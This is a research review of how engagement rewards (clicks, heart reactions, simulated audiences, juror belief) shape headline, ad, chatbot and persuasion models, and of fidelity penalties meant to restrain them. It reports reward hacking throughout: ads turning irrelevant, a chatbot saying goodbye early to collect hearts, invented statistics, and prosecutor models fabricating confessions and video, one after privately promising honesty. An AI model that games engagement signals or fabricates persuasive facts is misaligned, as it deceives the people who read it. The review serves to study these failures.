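| Headline | Clicks | Fidelity | Informativeness | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.335 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 1.240 |
| Vague | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.305 |

The specific headline now wins. It beats the vague one only if the weight on informativeness is above about 0.36, whatever λ is, because its 0.7 advantage in informativeness has to offset a 0.25 disadvantage in clicks. The fidelity term is still useful because, with informativeness weighted at 0.4, the specific headline beats the hyperbolic one only if λ is above about 0.33.

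The specific headline wins only narrowly, and the vague one would score highest again if its click score rose from 0.75 to 0.79. A model trained with a KL penalty would also still write all three headlines. If the reference model wrote them equally often and β were 0.1, the optimal model would write the specific headline 47% of the time, the vague one 35% and the hyperbolic one 18%. That is still a large improvement, because without the informativeness term it would write the vague headline 84% of the time.

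Multiplying all three scores separates the headlines more clearly. The specific one gets 0.43, the hyperbolic one 0.19 and the vague one 0.14. Requiring an informativeness score of at least 0.5, as well as a fidelity score of at least 0.9, would leave only the specific headline.

Pham and colleagues test for empty sentences by giving the checker the user's question in place of the source passages. If the checker still accepts the sentence, the sentence needed no evidence and earns no credit. For example, it might accept "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Headlines have no such question, but a developer could check each one against other articles on the same subject. "A change is coming that every bus rider should know about" would also fit a story about a new timetable or a closed route, while the specific headline would fit few other stories.

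Developers could also ask a judge to count omissions as errors. One prompt in *Rating Roulette* does this by listing missing key points as a form of inconsistency, along with contradictions and invented information. But an eight-word headline omits nearly everything in its article, so the judge has to decide which points are essential. Coverage scores depend on a similar choice about which questions to ask, since the vague headline does answer one reasonable question, "Whom does the change affect?"

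## Headline, advertising and chat systems that combine engagement with other goals

Few developers who train models on audience response have also used a checker that compares the text with its source. More often, they have trained the model to imitate human headlines, penalized clickbait style, limited length or scored helpfulness separately. These methods can keep text fluent or useful, but they don't necessarily keep it faithful to the source.

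### Imitating human headlines

*Clickbait?*, a 2019 paper on generating sensational headlines, trained a scorer to distinguish heavily commented headlines on Tencent News, a Chinese news site, from headlines written by a summarisation model, which tend to lose a story's sensational phrasing. On 100 test headlines labelled by 11 people, the scorer agreed with the majority 65% of the time. An alternative scorer, trained to distinguish headlines with many comments from those with few, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

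A generator that maximises such a weak score can soon find its mistakes. One headline read, in translation, "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", and the scorer gave it 0.99996 out of 1. The researchers' remedy was to combine two losses, which are quantities that training tries to reduce. L_RL falls when the generator writes headlines that score higher, and L_MLE falls when it gives more probability to the headline that a person wrote. For each article, training minimises

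L = (1 − s) × L_RL + s × L_MLE

where s is the scorer's rating of the human headline, between 0 and 1. If that headline rates 0.8, imitation gets 80% of the weight. If it rates 0.1, the generator mostly pursues a higher score, because imitating a dull headline would teach it to be dull.

The training data were more than two million posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, with headlines written by the posters. Most of these headlines rated close to zero. Imitation therefore had an average weight of only 0.24, and a few unnatural phrases reappeared. The researchers solved this by leaving out headlines that rated below 0.1. They then asked ten people to judge the headlines for 50 articles.

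| Source of the headline | Judged sensational | Judged fluent | Word overlap with the human headline (ROUGE-1, full test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation model | 42.6% | 80.0% | 34.5 |
| Generator with a fixed, equal mix of the losses | 51.8% | 79.4% | 35.1 |
| Generator with the mix set by s | 60.8% | 79.4% | 34.3 |
| Person | 57.8% | 80.6% | not applicable |

Imitating human headlines kept the generated ones fluent, but it is less certain to keep them faithful to the articles. Imitation has the most weight when the human headline is most sensational, and if that headline exaggerates, the generator learns to exaggerate too. Nobody rated whether the generated headlines agreed with the articles, and the steady word overlap shows only that they stayed on the subject.

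The published examples include both hyperbole and vagueness. For an article about black spots in photographs from a Nikon camera, the sensational generator kept the news but put "In Serious Trouble!" in front of it. For another article, the summarisation model produced a headline saying that smart watches would start to have smartphone features, while the sensational generator left out that news and produced "What you should know about smart watches!" The human judges answered only whether a headline was sensational, so their ratings can't distinguish hyperbole from vagueness.

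### Word overlap and predicted popularity

Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, wanted attractive headlines that still described the article. They collected the original headlines of CNN and Daily Mail stories and used the Daily Mail's comment counts as a measure of popularity, since only publishers can see click-through rates. To check this measure, they used comment counts to repeat an earlier study's tests of which headline features go with more clicks, and got the same result in seven of eight tests.

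Their popularity predictor estimated whether a headline would draw more comments than the median, and it was right 65.46% of the time. The headline system itself had two parts. One chose a sentence from the article, and the other rewrote that sentence as a headline. Reinforcement learning then trained the system with the reward

r = ROUGE-L + predicted popularity

ROUGE-L, which counts words that two texts share in the same order, compared the rewritten headline with the human one. It is a rough fidelity term because the score doesn't use the article itself. Unlike a one-way support checker, it penalises a vague headline, which shares few words with a specific human one. But like other word-overlap scores, it barely penalises a headline that turns a rise into a fall.

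Seventy-three people then compared the system with an earlier summarisation system that had no popularity training. When asked which headline they would click, they chose the popularity-trained system's in 236 of 374 cases (63.1%). The paper's abstract gives 71.03%, which doesn't match these counts. Participants also rated the grammar of the popularity-trained system's headlines higher, at 3.95 out of 5 compared with 3.64.

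To assess fidelity, participants read a human-written summary of the article and selected the headlines that were related to it. The new system received 77 selections and the old one 74. Relatedness is a weak test because a misleading headline can pass it. "Bus fares explode, leaving thousands stranded", for example, is related to an article about a bus fare rise. The system produced a similar error for an article whose human headline described a fashion trend for designs featuring weapons, drugs and body parts. It wrote that designers "create naked women and abandoned babies into their ranges", which is on topic but false if taken literally.

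The popularity predictor classified 44.06% of the new system's headlines as attractive, compared with 34.53% for the summarisation system. These figures deserve less trust than the human choices because Song and colleagues used the same kind of predictor for the reward and the evaluation. The predictor also classified only 24.53% of the human-written headlines as attractive, a smaller share than for any of the four machine systems. It may have been responding to a feature of machine-written text that has little to do with what readers like.

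Song and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the popularity score, the share of headlines classified as attractive fell from 44.06% to 40.96%. METEOR, an overlap measure that also counts synonyms, fell slightly from 18.07 to 17.53, so popularity training did not reduce overlap with the human headlines. But every version that used reinforcement learning kept the ROUGE-L term, so the ablation cannot show whether that term prevented reward hacking.

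### Steering a model while it writes

Aperstein and colleagues steer the headline model's choice of each next word with two smaller models, called guides:

log p(w) = log p_LM(w) + a × E(w) − b × C(w) + constant

Here p_LM(w) is the probability that the headline model gives to the word w. E(w) measures how strongly the headline, up to and including w, uses the chosen engagement devices, such as exaggeration or a curiosity gap. C(w) is the clickbait guide's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the headline is clickbait. The developer sets the weights a and b.

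Suppose the headline so far is "City bus fares", and the model gives "rise" and "explode" the same probability of coming next. If C is 0.2 with "rise" and 0.9 with "explode", and b is 1, "explode" becomes about half as likely as "rise". C can't exceed 1, so at this weight the guide can reduce one word's odds relative to another by at most a factor of about 2.7. Once a headline looks like clickbait, C is high for almost every continuation, so the guide has little influence on the words that follow.

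Aperstein and colleagues trained both guides on Reuters headlines, which they treated as neutral, and on versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to exaggerate one to three named devices. Since the guides must evaluate unfinished headlines, the training data also included every opening fragment of each headline, with less weight on the shortest ones. The clickbait guide separated neutral from rewritten headlines almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99), as the researchers expected with such artificial examples. The engagement guide detected lists and curiosity gaps more reliably than sensationalism and ambiguous references.

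The engagement guide learned what GPT-4o-mini writes when told to use a stylistic device, which may differ from what people click. Because the process uses no data on readers' behaviour, the system controls style but has no engagement reward.

The results consist of five headlines, each rewritten with the clickbait guide off (b = 0) and on (b = 1), with a fixed at 0.5. Aperstein and colleagues consider the guided versions more restrained and informative. The examples give mixed support at best for the claim about informativeness, because in three of the five the guided version drops a fact that the unguided one kept.

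- A headline reported that the footballer Harry Kane had broken a personal record and that Dortmund had lost. The unguided rewrite kept a "remarkable milestone" and the Dortmund defeat. The guided one asked whether Kane's "unstoppable form" might bring a new era of success, and mentioned neither.
- A headline reported a gambling boom in Venezuela. The unguided rewrite mentioned high-stakes bets, and the guided one only a "frenzied quest for luck".
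- A headline reported a $450 million Pentagon contract for Lockheed Martin. The guided rewrite called the deal "lucrative", left out the amount and asked what it would cost taxpayers.

Five examples can't establish a general tendency, but this outcome is unsurprising given the design. The guide penalises resemblance to clickbait, as did the direct penalty the Yale researchers tried in training, and nothing in the formula rewards a headline for keeping its facts. The researchers report no human ratings, click data or fidelity scores for the rewrites. They propose human judgements and real engagement data as the next step, along with separate penalties for individual devices such as curiosity gaps.

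### Personalised headlines

Personalised headline generators use each reader's past clicks to write a headline for that reader. Someone who often reads about golf may get a headline that names a golfer. The risk is that the generator puts a reader's favourite subject into the headline even when the story is about something else.

*Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation* (Yang, Lian and Ao, 2025) gives an example from the 2019 US Open golf tournament. Justin Rose had opened with a 65, matching a record Tiger Woods set in 2000. For a reader who had clicked on stories about Woods, an earlier personalised system produced a headline about Woods's first-round score. The paper's new system produced a headline saying that Rose had tied Woods's record with an opening 65, which is accurate and still mentions Woods.

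To discourage factual errors, Yang and colleagues added a final training stage with 6,346 articles. Each article had one headline with a high factual-accuracy score and a copy of it into which a set of rules had inserted an error. Training raised the probability of the first and lowered that of the second by minimising

L = −log P(accurate headline) − log(1 − P(corrupted headline))

This fidelity term works through examples prepared in advance, as DPO on fixed pairs does, rather than through a reward. From it, the generator learns to avoid only the kinds of factual error that the rules can insert. Leaving the news out of a headline is not a factual error, so the term doesn't teach the generator to avoid it.

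The table compares the system with older systems and with BART, the general-purpose model on which Yang and colleagues built it. FactCC automatically checks factual consistency. The personalisation score is the average similarity between a generated headline and those the reader had clicked before.

| System | FactCC | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Three older systems without personalisation | 53.3–65.1 | 2.66–2.71 |
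| Four older personalised systems | 50.2–52.7 | 3.31–3.93 |
| BART, without personalisation | 86.7 | 2.72 |
| Yang and colleagues' system | 89.3 | 2.88 |

The new system is far more faithful than the older personalised ones, but most of that advantage probably comes from BART, which scored 86.7 without personalisation or special training on facts. The new system is only slightly more personalised than BART. It may avoid inserting the wrong golfer partly because it gives readers' interests much less influence than the older systems do.

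The effect of the final training stage is unclear. The new system scored 2.6 points higher than BART, but it also has a different architecture and additional training on readers' clicks. No human rated the headlines, and Yang and colleagues did not report results for a version without the final stage. They also did not name the scorer that picked the accurate headlines for that stage. If it was FactCC, the generator trained on examples selected by the same checker that was later used to grade it.

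Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Personalized Headline Generation via Denoising Fake Interests from Implicit Feedback*, adjust readers' click histories to reduce the influence of clicks that don't reflect real interest. One reader of MSN, Microsoft's news site, spent less than ten seconds on 28% of the articles they clicked. Liu and colleagues attribute such short visits to accidental clicks and misleading headlines. They also suspect that major events, such as the 2020 American election, attract many people with no lasting interest in the subject. Their system gives more weight to articles that a reader spent longer on and less to stories that everybody clicked. This removes some of the credit that misleading headlines get for clicks, but the adjustment applies to the reader's profile and not to a reward for new headlines.

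The generator also has a built-in choice between copying and composing. For each next word, it uses the probability

P(w) = g × P_compose(w) + (1 − g) × P_copy(w)

where P_copy covers words that appear in the article. The value of g depends partly on a classifier's estimate of whether the story is breaking news. For breaking news, Liu and colleagues intend the generator to copy more, so that the headline keeps to the facts, and for other stories they let it reword more freely to suit the reader. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the system on a reward that combines several indicators of headline quality.

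Copying words from the article can't guarantee fidelity, since every word of the mistaken Tiger Woods headline appears in the article about Justin Rose. Copying also doesn't prevent vagueness, because the generator can copy uninformative words as easily as informative ones.

Liu and colleagues report the best results so far on a benchmark they built, with 1,000 readers and nearly 10,000 personalised headlines. Language models wrote its reference headlines. To remove inaccurate ones, the researchers used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning and discarded headlines that differed too much from the article. This filter should catch a headline about the wrong subject, but it may miss one that gets a fact about the right subject wrong.

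### Advertisements trained on clicks

For AdLlama, Meta's advertising model, Jiang and colleagues maximised

predicted click performance − β × KL divergence − α × length

where α sets the penalty for each additional token, or piece of a word. The click predictor learned from about seven million pairs of human-written ads. The two ads in a pair had the same image, title and target audience and differed only in their main text, and each had at least 2,000 impressions. On pairs it had not seen, the predictor picked the ad with the higher click-through rate about 57% of the time. Near-ties probably account for some of the errors, but the score was still a weak guide to what any one wording would do.

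The model hacked this score. Predicted performance kept rising during training, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The two penalties evidently did not prevent this, so Jiang and colleagues chose a version of the model from a suitable point in training. They monitored the model with a second click predictor, trained on different data, and had people compare a small number of ads.

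A second predictor is a sensible defence against the first one's errors, because the two are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. It doesn't protect against false claims that attract real clicks, because both predictors will learn to score ads with those claims highly. The people in the human comparison might have caught some of these ads, depending on what they knew about the products.

The live trial gives good evidence about clicks, since both groups used models built on Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model. But better wording may not explain the whole 6.7% increase, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (an average of 19.9 each, compared with 16.8). Meta's delivery system tends to show the variations that perform best, so having more to choose from may also have raised clicks.

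The trial recorded clicks, impressions and the numbers of ads and variations, none of which measures fidelity. A checker that compared each suggestion with the advertiser's original text would have caught an invented discount, but not an exaggeration already in that text.

The rise in variations suggests that advertisers found AdLlama's suggestions acceptable. They know their own products, and some would presumably reject a false claim. But an advertiser who profits from exaggeration is not a neutral judge of it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future click predictor could weight its score by the probability that an advertiser selects the text. The model would then receive less reward for claims that advertisers refuse to publish, so the reward would reflect some of their product knowledge. Jiang and colleagues also propose other goals for later work, including creativity and following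 an advertiser's instructions on tone.

### Reactions to a chatbot

Another Meta team trained a chatbot on love reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users can attach to replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that only about 0.1% of replies receive one. They chose this signal partly because new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation doesn't show that making replies more likely to receive hearts brings people back.

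Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would get a heart, or "love" reaction. They used a million examples, in which replies with hearts were over-represented and made up 10% of the total. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live tests, so the model predicted this one kind of response very well.

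The chatbot, based on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from expert annotators' judgements and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The love reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, while a KL penalty limited how much training changed it. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

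| Result | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions compared with the first version | no change | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase in "bye" is the clearest sign of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The farewell had little to do with why users liked the conversation, but the chatbot learned to say goodbye before the conversation was over. In the most heavily trained version, a user who typed gibberish several times got a warm farewell after each message.

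Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, because they found no repeated farewells at the lower one. But by their own word count, more than half of the increase had already happened at a weight of 0.1. Both versions trained on love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Such a change may be hard to notice in individual replies even when it is clear in the totals.

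The other rewards did not fully protect the qualities they measured. At the higher love weight, helpfulness fell by 0.25 points. The helpfulness scorer was trained on paired comparisons in the same way as the rewards behind DPO, so this drop means the original version would win about 56% of comparisons, against about 52% at the lower weight. Safety conflicted directly with love because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

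One reason may be that each reward had its own set of prompts. Replies to prompts in the love set were scored only for love, so a needless farewell was not penalized for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, replacing their weighted sum with a threshold, so that only replies that score highly for helpfulness can earn the love reward. They expect "bye" to pass this threshold only when the user is ready to leave.

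This system had no separate reward for fidelity. Han and colleagues observed that the love predictor seemed poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. They recommend checking factuality separately before releasing a model, but they report no factuality scores for the three versions. Their annotators may have preferred accurate replies, in which case the helpfulness reward indirectly encouraged some accuracy. The drop in helpfulness could mean that the replies became less accurate or merely less useful.

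The love reward made the chatbot end conversations too early. In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained about the opposite problem, replies that ended with a teaser for more. No cause has been established, so the complaints are not evidence that OpenAI trained the model on engagement.

### Which experiments isolate a fidelity term

Researchers would need to run the same generator with and without a fidelity term, and judge the results by an independent measure, to find out what the term prevents. Song and colleagues used such a term in every version they trained with reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues reported no version of their system without the final training stage. Neither Meta team included a fidelity term, so the most reliable comparisons, which come from live tests with users, show the effect of adding an engagement reward but not of restraining it.

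Aperstein and colleagues ran one generator with and without a restraint, but the restraint acts on clickbait style, and five pairs of headlines are too few to measure its effect. *Clickbait?* compares two ways of mixing imitation with the sensationalism score, but its human ratings don't include a generator trained on that score alone.

None of these experiments measured hyperbole and vagueness separately in a trained system's output. Aperstein and colleagues' engagement guide is the closest to a suitable tool, because it scores exaggeration and curiosity gaps separately. They tested it on GPT-4o-mini's artificial clickbait but reported no scores for their own rewrites. If it also works on ordinary headlines, researchers could use it to score a generator's output before and after adding a fidelity term, and see whether exaggeration fell while curiosity gaps became more common.

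## Simulated audiences, instructions to be truthful and penalties for fabrication

Using another language model as the audience makes it cheaper to compare several ways of training the same generator. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou told their generators to be truthful but put no fidelity term in the training objective, so they tested only the instruction. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared instructions with honest examples, a penalty for fabrication and training in recognising false claims.

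### Training on the choices of film characters

El and Zou trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

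For each training source, the model wrote two texts. GPT-4o-mini then read both while playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. As each character, it commented on the two texts and chose one. El and Zou fine-tuned one version of each model on the texts that most characters preferred. They trained a second version to predict the characters' comments as well, by minimising

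L = −log P(preferred text) − λ × Σ log P(each character's comments)

with λ, here the weight of the comments, set to 1. A comment can identify the part of a pitch that worked, whereas a choice shows only which pitch won.

GPT-4o then answered yes-or-no questions about each test text. For posts and campaign statements, one question was whether the text included any number that was not in its source. El and Zou call such additions disinformation. The table gives the results before and after training on comments.

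| Text and problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Campaign statements: invented numbers | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Campaign statements: populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Social media posts: invented numbers | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) |
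| Social media posts: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Qwen's 188.6% increase was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57, even though the characters preferred its new posts to its old ones 52.4% of the time. After training, Llama still invented numbers more often than Qwen did.

Some of the smaller changes could be chance. Qwen's 39.6% rise in misleading sales pitches comes from about four extra pitches, and the characters chose its trained version only 50.5% of the time. El and Zou's standard deviations come from asking GPT-4o the same questions three times, so they measure how consistent GPT-4o is. They don't show whether a different sample of products or a second training run would give the same result.

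The paper's abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3 is how many percentage points Llama's share of the characters' choices was above 50%; the experiment involved no sales. It also comes from the version trained only on preferred texts, while the 14.0% comes from the version trained on comments. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation, and only the social media figures all describe the same model.

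### Why the instruction did not hold

Every prompt included an instruction to stick to the source. The social media prompt, for example, was for a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". The instruction didn't prevent most of the problems from becoming more common after training. The untrained models were given the same instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how much larger the increases would have been without it.

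The simulated audience members saw only the two competing texts, so they could not tell whether a detail came from the source. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no figure, the version trained on preferred texts gave the correct one, and the version trained on comments gave 80. A pitch for a watch case included the phrase "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. When the audience prefers a text like this, fine-tuning pairs the instruction to be faithful with a text that violates it, so the model learns to respond to that instruction with invented details.

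But choosing the better of two posts can at most double the share that contain an invented number. For Qwen, that would be a rise from 1.66% to about 3.3%, and only if every such post won. Qwen's rate rose to 4.79%. With counts this small, chance could explain the excess, but fine-tuning may also have made the model less accurate regardless of which posts won. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that fine-tuning on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made models less truthful, and that fine-tuning on ordinary Reddit posts did so to a similar extent. El and Zou could have separated the effect of selecting winners from the effect of fine-tuning itself by training another version on texts picked at random.

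### Checks on the simulation

El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human labels on 20 texts for each question. The answers matched the labels on 18 texts for four of the questions and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. Only ten texts in each sample were free of the problem, too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of clean posts, that would add about 10 posts in 1,024, more than half of Qwen's original 17.

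The question about numbers also covers only one kind of false claim. It would probably catch "thousands stranded" in the hyperbolic bus headline but not "fares explode", and a vague post with no numbers always passes.

In a second check, 38 people compared sales pitches for 49 products. They picked the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, and the simulated customers had picked it 55.9% of the time. This match is good evidence that the simulated customers' taste in sales pitches resembled people's. The reported p-value treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the result is somewhat less certain than it looks. El and Zou did not repeat the check for posts or campaign statements, where most of the invented numbers appeared, or test whether people preferred the pitches with false claims.

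*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the small number of simulated personas "a significant limitation". El and Zou's results support this criticism. When they replaced the film characters with demographic profiles, such as a 27-year-old man in a city with little education and a low income, and retrained the models, populist language and misrepresentation still increased, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average across the two models and two training methods. But invented numbers in campaign statements, which had risen by about 25% on average with the film characters, showed no average change. For social media, the new audience reduced Qwen's increase in invented numbers from 188.6% to 77.4% when it trained on comments. When it trained only on preferred posts, the increase became an 11.9% decrease. Training for engagement can therefore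 increase or decrease invented numbers, depending on the simulated audience.

### A courtroom where fabrications can be counted

Wei and colleagues chose a task in which fabrication is easier to identify. They used 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, each with a numbered list of evidence. One model plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. Another plays a juror, who sees only the charge and what the prosecutor says. The prosecutor speaks three times, and after each speech the juror gives the probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

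The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO on 1,121 of the trials, and the other 100 served as a test. The reward was

r = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only encourages the prosecutor to lay out its answer correctly. This is an engagement reward in which the audience's response is a change of belief instead of a click.

To measure how the prosecutor persuaded the juror, Wei and colleagues listed 42 strategies and classed 11 as misaligned. Some distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. Others are coercive, such as dictating the probability the juror should reach, impersonating an official or misstating the burden of proof. A separate copy of the juror's model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, checked each game for every strategy and listed any invented facts. Human annotators reviewed 30 games and agreed with 95%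 of its judgments on the misaligned strategies.

After 100 training steps, both prosecutors moved the stubborn juror from 0.10 to 0.96, a shift of 0.86. Before training, the shift was 0.49 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.37 for the larger one. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. The smaller model invented evidence in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror and in nearly all games after training against a stubborn one.

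In one case, the defendants were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor's first speech, which relied mainly on real evidence, moved the juror to 0.45. In its second speech, it cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and every trial in the collection predates surveillance video.

Fabricating evidence was an easy way to win, because the juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". Fabrication would presumably have worked less well on a juror who could question the prosecutor or see the list. Wei and colleagues correlated each strategy with the juror's final belief across 8,800 games, adjusting for differences between trials, prosecutor models and prompts. Misrepresentation, coercion and fabrication had some of the highest correlations, but logical argument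 also had a high one. Any of these strategies could increase the reward, and training favoured whichever the model could find and use most easily.

Fabrication also carried over to other tasks. The larger model had trained only on trials, but it invented more than twice as many facts per conversation when it played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

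### Instructions and honest examples

The standard prompt already told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. Wei and colleagues also tried a stronger prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this prompt reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one.

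Wei and colleagues then added examples of honest persuasion. Either the model itself or a stronger one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, argued 200 of the training trials, and the researchers kept 614 games in which the checker found no misaligned strategy. Fine-tuning on the model's own honest games reduced misaligned strategies by 19.2% for the smaller model and 27.2% for the larger. Fine-tuning on GPT-5.4-mini's games reduced them by 45.1% and 16.4%, respectively.

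Most of this improvement disappeared once reinforcement learning began to reward belief change alone, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In its private reasoning, one prosecutor listed the legitimate strategies it would use and wrote that it would make no false claims. It then gave the court a letter whose date and verification appeared nowhere in the evidence.

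The tilting formula suggests why such measures are fragile. Guidance and examples change how often the model invents facts at the start of training, but not how much reward an invented fact earns. Wei and colleagues weighted the KL penalty at 0.01. With that weight, if an invented confession gained only 0.1 more belief than an honest argument, its probability relative to the argument's would be multiplied by about 22,000 at the exact optimum. A hundred steps of training stop far short of the optimum but move the model in the same direction, and an instruction that halves the starting rate of invention does little to offset that shift.

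### Penalties for misaligned strategies

Wei and colleagues next changed the reward itself:

r = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

This is a weighted sum, like the composite objectives for headlines. The part of the penalty that covers invented and misrepresented evidence is a fidelity term, and the rest covers coercion. All the models trained with this penalty also had the guidance in their prompts. The table shows the change in misaligned strategies and in belief shift after 200 steps, with the smaller model first. The percentages appear to be relative to each model's own starting point.

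| Preparation before training with the penalty | Misaligned strategies | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's honest games | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

Models trained on their own honest games ended up close to those with guidance only. Without the penalty, belief shift had risen by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger, so making the models honest made them considerably less persuasive. The combination in the last row was still the best safeguard, with a balance of persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor, and when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror in the tests.

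The combination probably worked best because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes four speeches that shift belief by 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, and that every speech uses two misaligned strategies. Each speech loses 0.6 points, so subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty and the most persuasive speech still wins. If the last speech is honest, the rewards become 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, and training favours the honest speech. A model that has learned from GPT-5.4-mini's games is more likely to write an honest speech that also persuades. Its own earlier games contain only arguments it could already make, which would explain why they added so little.

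The penalty reduced coercion much more than it reduced distortion. Coercive phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief" are easy to drop without weakening the case, while an invented confession may be the strongest argument available. If honest arguments would bring the juror to 0.5 and an invented confession to 0.9, the confession adds 0.4 points and the penalty subtracts 0.3, so fabricating still raises the prosecutor's score. If honest arguments would reach 0.7, the confession adds only 0.2 and fabricating lowers the score. The remaining incentive to fabricate is therefore strongest where the real evidence is weakest. The penalty also applies only once per strategy, so a prosecutor who has invented one fact can invent more without further penalty.

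The main results don't show how many fabrications the penalty prevented, because a game with one invented fact and a game with six both count as using one misaligned strategy. The checker that supplied the penalty also graded the final results, so the models may have improved partly by learning to satisfy that checker. The 30 games that people reviewed included some from models trained with the penalty, which makes a large error less likely.

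In the theft case, the prosecutor with guidance, honest examples and the penalty combined did not use the confession or the video. It relied on the clothes found under a bed, the defendants' denials and a remark one of them made on arrest, and after two speeches the juror had reached 0.82. But neither speech mentioned the testimony of Mrs Ackerman, who said that she had carried the bag into the front room and didn't know how it got into the back room, where the constable found the clothes. The 11 misaligned strategies did not include leaving out unhelpful evidence, and general claims of certainty, such as calling the evidence overwhelming, did not count as misrepresentation.

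### Why recognising fabrications was not enough

Some fabrications may be mistakes, which a model might stop making if it could recognise them. Wei and colleagues tested this by taking invented facts from the prosecutors' speeches and asking the prosecutors whether each was true. The model made fewer errors when it was shown only the case and the evidence than when it was asked in the middle of a trial it was prosecuting. Models also became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, even though the later fabrications were easier to recognise. The trained prosecutors therefore sometimes accepted their own inventions as evidence, so they were not always lying.

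Wei and colleagues then trained the prosecutors to tell true statements from false ones while they continued to learn from belief change. The training used 481 examples of each of four kinds: invented facts, real evidence, real evidence reworded, and real evidence with one detail changed. The last two kinds prevented the models from relying on length or style. Accuracy on new examples became nearly perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies per game barely changed. The models trained with the penalty used far fewer misaligned strategies but did not improve significantly at recognising fabrications.

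The extra training rewarded the prosecutor for correctly answering questions about statements, but it did not lower the reward for using an invented confession during a trial, so the prosecutor still had a reason to use one. Developers should expect the same of a headline generator that can check its own work. Its ability to spot false headlines matters only if they lose reward or are never published.

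Better recognition may still have reduced the number of invented facts, which the count of strategies does not measure. It might also help a model respond to a penalty, because a model that mistakes its inventions for evidence has trouble learning which sentences to avoid. Wei and colleagues did not report a version trained both ways.

### How closely these rewards resemble clicks

In both experiments, as in headline writing, the audience can't see the source, so an invented detail that makes the text more appealing can earn a reward. But real readers know things from other sources and may distrust an outlet that has misled them before, while each simulated choice or trial starts afresh.

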